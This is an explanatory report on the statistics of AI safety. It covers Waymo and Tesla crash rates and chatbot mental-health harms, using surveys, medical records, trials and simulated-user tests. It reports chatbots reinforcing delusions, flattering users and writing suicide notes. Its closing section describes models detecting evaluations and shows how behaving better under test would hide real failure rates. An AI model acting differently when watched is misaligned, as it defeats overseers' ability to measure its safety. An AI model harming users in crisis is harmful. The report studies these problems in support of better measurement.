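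Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. It divides the city into small areas, calculates the human crash rate in each, and weights each rate by its own mileage in that area. Busy central districts have more crashes per mile, so a robotaxi that drives mostly downtown gets a higher benchmark than the city average. The method matches areas, but not particular streets, times of day or kinds of trip, so Quartz (2026) overstated the match when it described the result as a comparison with people "traveling identical routes".

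Adjusting for area and period appears to matter more than the better-known adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 2.5 times the 1.49 per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47, and the remaining factor of 1.7 must come mostly from differences in area and period. The gap is much wider in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark there concentrates on the streets its cars use, whereas the IIHS figure covers a whole region that includes Oakland.

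Without either adjustment, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would still be 55% below the human rate in the IIHS study. However, that comparison includes slight injuries in Waymo's data that people would not have reported, and the periods and cities differ a little. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore much less certain than whether it has one.

Airbag deployments are probably the best of Waymo's measures for checking the result, because an airbag either deploys or doesn't and Waymo doesn't adjust this comparison for unreported crashes by human drivers. Some of those unreported crashes involve airbag deployments, so the 82% may be an understatement.

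Serious injuries are rarer. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had three crashes with serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. An interval based on three crashes puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. The numbers for individual cities can be too small to interpret. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction for the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the distance driven there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no such crashes.

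### The critics and Waymo's replies

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) explains why such figures had not convinced several researchers. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controlled what it released. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes for anyone to download.

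The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, answers part of Liu's objection, because its researchers chose their own method, which did not need Waymo's corrections. But they still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. Two of them had also written a checklist for such studies with a group that included Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research.

Liu also objected that Waymos mostly drive on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while people use highways. Both comparisons exclude freeways from the human figures, which removes the most obvious mismatch, but a smaller one remains in the IIHS data. About 37% of the human crashes happened on roads with limits of at least 45 miles per hour, compared with 6% of Waymo's. The researchers could not adjust for this because nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit.

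A stronger objection to the injury figures is that the cars are often empty. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Waymos in California carry no passenger for about half their mileage. He expects a robotaxi to cause only a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi, because it carries half a person on average, while a taxi with a driver carries one and a half.

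A rough check with the IIHS data suggests that empty cars explain part of Waymo's advantage in injury rates, but not most of it. Of the 64 police-reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Six of those led to an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo. If unknown outcomes are counted as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's injury rate was 75% below the human rate. It would have been 66% below if the crashes of empty cars had been as harmful as those of occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

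Empty driving also affects estimates of how many crashes Waymo has prevented. The company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes assumes that people would have driven all of those 271 million miles. If half of the miles were empty and passengers would otherwise have driven themselves directly, two Waymo miles replaced one human mile. The crash rate for the same trips would then be 64% lower than with human drivers, instead of 82%. A ride that replaces a bus journey or a walk adds a car to the road, so it may not prevent any crashes.

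On Waymo's figures, its cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced (3.77 ÷ 0.67) before injury crashes increased. If they replaced no human driving, any amount of driving would increase injury crashes. Waymo therefore uses the wrong break-even point when it argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service led to more crashes.

Waymo's crash rates combine data from different software versions, which can hide a change in safety after an update. Koopman says a bad update could turn the fleet into "a death machine" overnight, and wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo says it tests each release before using it on the road, and that it pools versions because smaller samples give less certain results. Pooling is becoming less necessary as the fleet grows. Waymo added about 50 million miles between April and June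 2026. Human drivers would have had about 11 crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, enough to reveal within three months if a new version had lost most of its advantage over them.

Other problems don't show up in the crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. The same month, many of its cars got stuck at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim also needs information about the remote workers who help the cars. Waymo responds that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. An audit of procedures doesn't show how often the workers prevented a crash, although passengers benefit from that help even if nobody measures it.

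A car can also contribute to a crash without touching anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing hit its car, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that were not part of the collision. This treats both kinds of driver alike, but it favours whichever kind more often contributes to crashes by stopping in the wrong place.

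The same review covered 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only four seemed to involve mixed or unclear fault, though the accounts came from Waymo. Consistent with this, Waymos in the IIHS study ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

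A lower crash rate than human drivers is also a modest standard, since the human rate includes crashes by people who are drunk or looking at a phone. If such drivers caused 30% of crashes in 5% of the miles, the rate for everyone else would be about 3.0 per million miles instead of 4.06, and Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study would shrink from 68% to 57%. Nobody can calculate the real figure properly, because nobody knows how many miles impaired drivers travel.

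### Do the cars cause fewer deaths?

By late 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had been in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light in San Francisco, killing a passenger in one of them. According to Shaban, the six vehicles struck included an empty Waymo, and this was the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcycle in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo from behind as the car entered a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI.

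Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing fatal crashes by miles driven gives Waymo a higher death rate than the average American driver. Waymo had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one every 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. But a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have two or more deaths in that distance 47% of the time.

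The division also mixes units. The national figure is the number of deaths, with each death counted once however many vehicles were in the crash. Waymo's figure is the number of fatal crashes involving its cars. By that method, each of the six vehicles struck in San Francisco would be counted as having been in a fatal crash.

The IIHS data provide a better benchmark because they count human drivers' involvement in fatal crashes the same way. On roads other than freeways in Waymo's areas, the rate was 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. If Waymo had been in only the two described above, the chance of so few at the human rate would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

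Small changes to the data or the benchmark would weaken that result. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, which had slowed but still hit him. He died, and police said nobody was at fault. Adding this crash, and 30 million miles for the intervening weeks and for cities outside Waymo's table, raises the chance of so few fatal crashes at the benchmark rate from 6% to about 10%. The benchmark may also be too high for the slower streets Waymo drives on. If the right rate were half as high, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes in the 271 million miles would be 43%.

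Waymos have caused no deaths, according to present accounts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 such deaths per 100 million miles. But there is no matching count of fatal crashes that human drivers caused in the same places.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and it doesn't publish deaths as a separate category. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than eight years to drive that far, although its fleet is growing. The figures on serious injuries make a lower death rate likely, but they do not measure it.

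### Tesla's benchmark

Unlike driverless cars, Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) requires a person to supervise it at all times, so its crash rate reflects the driver and the software together. Tesla usually measures safety by the distance driven between collisions. The table combines figures from Tesla's reports, as given in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

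| Driving | Miles per major collision | How much lower the FSD rate is |
|---|---|---|
| FSD with a supervising driver, November 2025 | 5.1 million | |
| Tesla driven manually with active safety features, February 2026 | 2.2 million | 57% |
| Tesla driven manually without them, February 2026 | 855,000 | 83% |
| US average, February 2026 | 660,000 | 87% |

The widely repeated claim of seven times fewer major collisions matches the comparison with the US average. The ratio is about 2.3 when the comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, turned on. Most of the claimed advantage therefore disappears when the benchmark is a similar car.

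Differences in vehicle age can skew comparisons of crash rates. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that Tesla's fine print describes the "US Average" as cars more than 12 years old, and he dismisses the report as "marketing puffery". Newer cars tend to have better brakes and more crash-prevention technology, whoever is driving. Waymo addressed this objection more directly in a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models.

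The comparison also depends on what counts as a major collision. To calculate its US average, Tesla assumes nearly 5 million major collisions a year. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes of all severities in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. "Major" must therefore cover about half of the vehicles in police-reported crashes, or more than four-fifths of the crashes. If Tesla's sensors use a stricter definition for its own cars, those cars would look safer than average even if they were equally safe.

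Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid", because the same sensors record every collision. This removes differences in vehicle age and crash definition, at least when both groups have the safety features on. But drivers still choose when to turn FSD on. They may avoid using it in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, and those who pay for it may be more careful or drive at different times. When a driver takes over at a difficult moment, the next few miles also count as driven without FSD.

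Some critics distrust the data. One, quoted by The Verge Today, puts "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions". A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a California judge's December 2025 ruling that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively.

### How road mix creates an advantage

The oldest objection to Tesla's figures is that they don't account for road type. Its quarterly reports focused on Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways. According to Hareyan, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles across all roads. Highways have no traffic lights and few pedestrians or crossing cars, so they usually have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

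Suppose that a driver-assistance system has no effect on safety. With or without it, cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on highways and once per million miles in cities. People use the system mostly on highways.

| | Highway miles | City miles | Highway crashes | City crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90 million | 10 million | 18 | 10 | 0.28 |
| System off | 30 million | 70 million | 6 | 70 | 0.76 |

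The crash rate appears to be 63% lower with the system on, although the system does nothing. Even if the system raised the crash rate by 20% on both kinds of road, the overall rate with it on would be 0.34, still 56% lower than the rate without it.

An analyst can remove this effect by comparing each road type separately, or by calculating how many crashes manual drivers would have had with the system's mix of roads. In the example, they would have had 0.2 × 90 + 1 × 10 = 28 crashes, the same number as with the system on. Waymo's adjustment for areas within a city works the same way.

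Tesla has published separate highway figures in Europe. According to EVwire (2026), cars using FSD had no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres on highways in five countries between April and July 2026. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres. At that rate, the FSD cars would have had 8.6 collisions, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 5,000. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, though drivers may have chosen easier conditions for FSD.

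EVANNEX (2026), a seller of Tesla accessories, concluded that FSD was 8.5 times safer on highways. That number seems to come from treating zero collisions as one. The rule of three supports a weaker claim, that the collision rate was at least 2.9 times lower.

FSD cars covered about 65 million kilometres on all roads in that period, 64% of them on highways. A single ratio for all roads is fair only if manual driving has the same mix of roads or the analyst adjusts for the difference. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* that by September Tesla was claiming 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres. The company published the figures to support its application for approval across the EU.

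Comparing crash rates on the same kinds of roads still would not show how safe FSD is without a driver supervising it. If the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every million kilometres, and the driver corrects 95% of these mistakes, there will be one crash every 20 million kilometres. Software that makes ten times as many of these mistakes would have the same crash rate if drivers corrected 99.5% of them. If the drivers fell asleep, the second system would crash ten times as often as the first.

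## Surveys, health records and simulated conversations

Waymo's safety can be compared with that of human drivers. The equivalent comparison for a chatbot is with the number of suicides or psychotic episodes its users would have had without it, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have tried to estimate that number with medical records, surveys and randomised trials. Others test how chatbots reply to simulated people in crisis, without measuring harm to real users.

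### Observed and expected deaths

Suppose that 900 million people use a chatbot, and that similar people who don't use it die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year. If the chatbot has no effect on anyone, then

expected deaths = 900 million × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 a year

Sam Altman has made a similar calculation. According to Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?*, he started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that a tenth of those people talk to ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500 a week, or 78,000 a year. This is an estimate of how many users die by suicide, whether or not ChatGPT contributed. Amanda Lee, a clinical psychologist quoted in the article, says that treating it as the number of deaths caused by ChatGPT "conflates coincidence with causation".

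If the chatbot raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, about 810 more or fewer of them would die each year. The nine deaths in DogeDesigner's count are consistent with either change, since they amount to about one in 9,000 of the deaths expected in a single year.

Epidemiologists handle such questions by dividing the observed number of deaths by the expected number. The 810 extra deaths would give a ratio of 1.01. An excess of that size would be larger than chance usually produces, because a Poisson count with a mean of 81,000 stays within about 560 of that mean 95% of the time. The main obstacle is that nobody has either number. The observed count must include every suicide among users, whether or not anyone blamed the chatbot, but death certificates don't record chatbot use and the company rarely learns that a user has died. The expected count must be accurate to well within 1%. If the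 right background rate were 9.1 instead of 9.0, the expected number would rise by 900, which is more than the 810 extra deaths.

Finding a suicidal conversation shortly before a death doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to it either. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which would mean 1.35 million people in any given week. If their suicide risk during such a week were, for illustration, 100 times the average, about 12,000 people a year would die soon after such a conversation even if the chatbot's replies made no difference.

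### Who turns to a chatbot

Comparing users with non-users can mislead because the two groups differ in ways that also affect their risk, a problem called confounding. Suppose that 10% of non-users are in distress, that people in distress die by suicide at a rate of 45 per 100,000 a year, and that everyone else does at a rate of 5 per 100,000. The overall rate among non-users is then 9 per 100,000. If 15% of the chatbot's users are in distress, their rate is 11 per 100,000, or 22% higher, even if the chatbot has no effect on suicide risk. A difference of only a quarter of a percentage point in the share of distressed people would produce a gap as large as the 1% effect.

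Distressed people seem to seek out chatbots. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of about 1,800 American adults, 35% said they used AI in a typical week to discuss or manage mental health concerns. Respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of doing so. Some of them may have no alternative, since people with suicidal thoughts often struggle to get timely help (*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 2026).

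Other differences point the opposite way. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in the spring of 2025, 10% of whom used AI every day. Of these daily users, 34% had a household income of at least $100,000, compared with 18% of the others. Daily users were also younger, better educated and more often male.

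In the same survey, 32% of daily users had at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, income and similar factors, Perlis and colleagues found that daily users had 29% higher odds of it. If AI caused the whole unadjusted gap, about six in every 100 daily users would be depressed because of it, which would be a serious public health problem. If the gap exists only because depressed people use AI more, AI caused none of it. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit both explanations equally well, and that neither may be true.

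People who used AI once a day scored 1.1 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.9 points higher. This is slight evidence against a causal effect, because if AI caused depression, heavier use would probably raise scores more. But the two estimates are too uncertain to rule out a larger effect from heavier use.

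Whether a survey finds a difference can also depend on which groups it compares. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 952 people about distress from experiences that can precede psychosis. People who had used generative AI scored about the same as people who never had (13.9 and 13.1). But those who used it at least several times a day averaged 21.8, compared with 12.7 for less frequent users. Heavy use may make such experiences worse, or people who have them may use chatbots more.

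*Beyond Frequency* found no association between how often Chinese university students used AI and their depressive symptoms, after adjusting for other differences. Students who used it for translation or looking things up had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for programming or help with writing had slightly more. The association was stronger for writing help than for companionship. These patterns probably arise because different students use AI for different things, not because translating with it protects them from depression and drafting an essay with it causes depression.

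### Deaths that don't happen

If a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend instead of taking an overdose, no incident database records it. Nobody files a lawsuit, and the person may not know what would have happened otherwise. Incident counts therefore include some of the harm a product causes but none of the harm it prevents. If a chatbot caused 500 suicides a year and prevented 1,310, there would be 810 fewer suicides among its users than expected, but the public would hear only about some of the 500.

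Crisis lines have the same problem. Fortune carried an Associated Press report in April 2026 that the suicide rate among young American adults had fallen 11% over the first two and a half years of the 988 hotline. Whatever part the hotline played, nobody could list the people it saved, because they appear only as a difference between two rates.

Some evidence suggests that people feel helped by chatbots. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21. According to a newsletter on youth mental health from OCMH (2026), 13% of the 1,058 respondents had asked AI for advice when they were sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those who had found it at least somewhat helpful. But a reply can feel helpful while encouraging someone to avoid treatment, and anyone who died after bad advice could not answer the survey. The 93% figure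 doesn't show whether chatbots prevented any deaths, or how many.

A company could prevent more deaths than it causes and still be at fault for failures it could have fixed cheaply.

### What doctors write down

Psychiatric records let researchers look for harm without relying on journalists or lawyers to report it. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The researchers searched more than 10 million clinical notes, dated between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with six.

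The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as learning about their illness or feeling less lonely. A search of news stories would probably have missed nearly all of these cases.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but this isn't an incident rate because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The records include a case only if chatbot use came up and someone wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". Notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time, and he thinks staff awareness explains part of the increase. Publicity can therefore distort counts from medical records as well as counts from news databases.

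In a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. They found 73 with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. In 28 of these cases, or 0.013% of all the patients, the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to find recipes.

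Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but these figures aren't comparable. Theirs is the share of psychiatric patients whom a chatbot seemed to make worse over more than three years, while OpenAI's are a share of users in a week and a share of messages. The Danish study is a better comparison. Its 11 cases of delusions were 0.02% of patients, which is fairly close to Vanderbilt's figure, but both studies drew only on what staff had chosen to write down.

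Psychiatrists have little reason to record harmless chatbot use, such as a patient asking ChatGPT for a recipe. It would therefore be an even worse mistake to conclude that chatbots harm 62% of users with psychosis because 28 of the 45 documented chatbot users were harmed.

Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became notorious for flattering its users. Bergson and colleagues mention this but say that their study can't establish causation. Growth in use alone could explain the timing. Based on the user counts that Mengesha and colleagues collected, at least four-fifths of all the time people had spent as ChatGPT users by April 2026 also came after that release.

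Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 harmless users. This may mean that people are especially vulnerable to chatbots when an illness is beginning. It may also be because doctors tend to ask new patients in detail about the weeks before the illness, and may not ask patients they have treated for years. The researchers judged that a chatbot had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18, it seemed to amplify existing symptoms.

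Bergson and colleagues recommend routinely asking psychiatric patients about AI use. That would also identify patients who use AI without being harmed, providing the missing denominator. It would improve on collections of volunteered cases such as *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analysed 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Such reports can show what the harm looks like, but not how common it is.

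### Following the same people for a year

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show whether chatbot use or distress came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people's use of chatbots for company increased, they later tended to report more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. People who scored lower on a broader and more stable measure of social connection went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict lower scores on that measure.

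Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, finds the first of these directions more surprising. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that turning to AI for company can "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". But that finding comes from the cruder of the two measures, and the researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

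*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the service intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those with sustained use had lower wellbeing. The indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). The analysis suggests that users were worse off mainly because they spent less time with other people. However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at once, so the same pattern would appear if people became depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to Character.AI.

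Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey. This may not matter much for mild loneliness, but it could matter a great deal for severe harm, because people who have died cannot answer a questionnaire and people in hospital are less likely to.

Finnish researchers compared the Reddit posts of people who had started using Replika, a companion chatbot, with those of other Reddit users. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, and describes the work as one of the first causal studies of its kind. But the researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one after a bereavement or a break-up. Such an event can cause both the distress and the decision to download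 Replika. Unless the comparison group had suffered similar losses, distress caused by those losses would be wrongly attributed to the chatbot.

### Randomised trials

Randomly assigning people to a chatbot removes confounding, because the groups then differ only by chance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and saw other people less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so this result could be confounded, as in a survey. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge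 that holidays or the season could explain the changes they saw across all groups.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a control group that played word games instead of talking to a companion chatbot. They found that the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social lives after three weeks. With only 183 participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

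*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned people to a version and to emotional or political topics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

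After a month, the warmer chatbots had made no measurable difference to emotional health, with an estimated effect of zero (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). People who discussed emotional topics were slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues also found that people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But in the British study, people who talked about their feelings every day were no worse off than those who had talked to the chatbot once. The political conversations may therefore have helped people, rather than the emotional ones harming them. This is uncertain because the comparison with the single-conversation group was not randomised.

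Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed it. They estimate that one more person developed the pattern for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political conversations with a cold one. The pattern is far more common than anything recorded in an incident database, but also far milder.

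None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. At the background rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, one would expect 0.02 suicides among 3,534 people in four weeks. A standard formula shows how many people a trial would need:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (r₀ + r₁) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the yearly suicide rate without the chatbot and r₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 gives 80% power, as in the RAND formula for driverless cars.

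| Effect of the chatbot on the suicide rate | People needed in each group for one year |
|---|---|
| Doubles it | 260,000 |
| Raises it by 10% | 18 million |
| Raises it by 1% | 1.75 billion |

A trial large enough to detect the 810 extra deaths would therefore need more people than use ChatGPT. Trials can measure average wellbeing instead, but the average may barely change when a few people are severely harmed. If the chatbot lowered the wellbeing of one person in 1,000 by two standard deviations, the average would fall by 0.002 standard deviations. The interval in the British trial extended 25 times that far in each direction, so the trial could not have reliably detected such a fall.

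The trials' conditions were also mild. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used the chatbot for an average of about five minutes a day, and the British researchers monitored people's welfare throughout. No ethics committee would approve a trial in which people known to be suicidal exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, as several people in the lawsuits had.

### Simulated people in crisis

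Researchers can reproduce such situations with simulated users. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Its software played users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour in the chatbots' replies. The tests covered 77 versions of AI models, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

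According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce then used the patterns to make its simulated users behave more like real ones. This is better than inventing the users' behaviour, but outsiders cannot check whether the patterns were typical. If the scans missed people who hint at suicide without mentioning it, the simulated users would be too easy to recognise as at risk.

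Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions, but most still helped too readily with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been obvious. A model might recommend getting help and then write the note anyway. Transluce counts this as progress because older models more often produced the harmful material without recommending help. But a test that only looks for a hotline number would pass many dangerous replies.

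OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way. Anthropic and Google also pointed to their safeguards. The results support the companies' claim of improvement and are more independent than OpenAI's own tests, but they do not show how many real users received a bad reply before or after the improvement.

### Four thousand prompts for teenagers

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested a single product, ChatGPT for Teens, in more depth. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026, promising "stronger built-in safety protections". The nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute used more than 4,000 prompts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October. Testers ran a set of these prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch.

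ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But after the launch, it failed to refer a teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms. Some protections had weakened since the summer. Using the same prompts both times makes the comparison fairer than one between unrelated tests, but any other changes OpenAI made to its models in those weeks could have contributed to the decline.

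The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it. The institute takes money from the technology industry, including makers of products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

The testers also checked whether parents would be warned. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A parent would probably expect an alert when a child writes openly about suicide, but OpenAI describes these notifications as a feature for "limited high-risk situations" and could argue that no alert was due in these tests.

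Twelve accounts are too few to measure a rare harm, but they are enough to reveal a common failure. If alerts had worked half the time, independently for each account, the chance of getting none from 12 accounts would be about 1 in 4,000. Tests have a major advantage over incident counts because testers can create the situation as often as they like.

### From a failure share to an incident rate

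A test measures how often a chatbot fails once a hard situation has arisen. To get a rate, one also needs to know how often the situation arises:

bad replies per conversation = share of conversations with the situation × share of bad replies in it

Suppose that chatbot C offers companionship and chatbot D helps with homework. The numbers are invented.

| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies in a crisis test | 5% | 25% |
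| Conversations in which a user is in crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Bad replies per million conversations | 500 | 125 |

D does five times worse in the test, but C gives four times as many bad replies per conversation because many more of its users are in crisis. The test result is still useful to someone choosing a chatbot for a suicidal friend, while a regulator working out where most of the harm occurs needs the last row.

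A test's failure rate also depends on its mix of situations. Axios notes that leading chatbots have become better at spotting open statements of suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle hints in long conversations. If a chatbot failed 2% of the time when the danger was obvious and 30% when it was subtle, a test with equal numbers of both would show a 16% failure rate. The rate in real use would be 3.4% if 95% of cases were obvious, and 24.4% if 80% were subtle.

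In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests in this field use small sets of simulated prompts with an "unknown relationship" to how people really write. They compared such tests with 20,000 real conversations. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for mental health support, so they have an interest in the answer, but the criticism is sound. Real conversations are also limited as evidence because they rarely involve crises. If 20,000 conversations contained 30 crises and the chatbot handled all of them well, its true failure rate in crises could still be nearly 10%, by the rule of three.

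Nor can tests with simulated users measure how often a bad reply leads to an injury, because a simulated user can't be hurt.

### When a model suspects a test

Test results are also a reliable guide only if a chatbot treats simulated users as it would treat real ones, which is becoming less certain. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Those evaluations tested for misbehaviour by the model, not for bad replies to people in distress. A model may also suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently.

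If a chatbot does behave differently when it detects a test, the error in its measured failure rate could be large. Suppose a chatbot fails 20% of real conversations about suicide, detects 80% of tests, and fails only 2% of the tests it detects. Its measured failure rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. An older model that also fails 20% of real conversations but never detects a test would score 20%. The newer model's failure rate would appear almost three-quarters lower, even though it was no safer for users.

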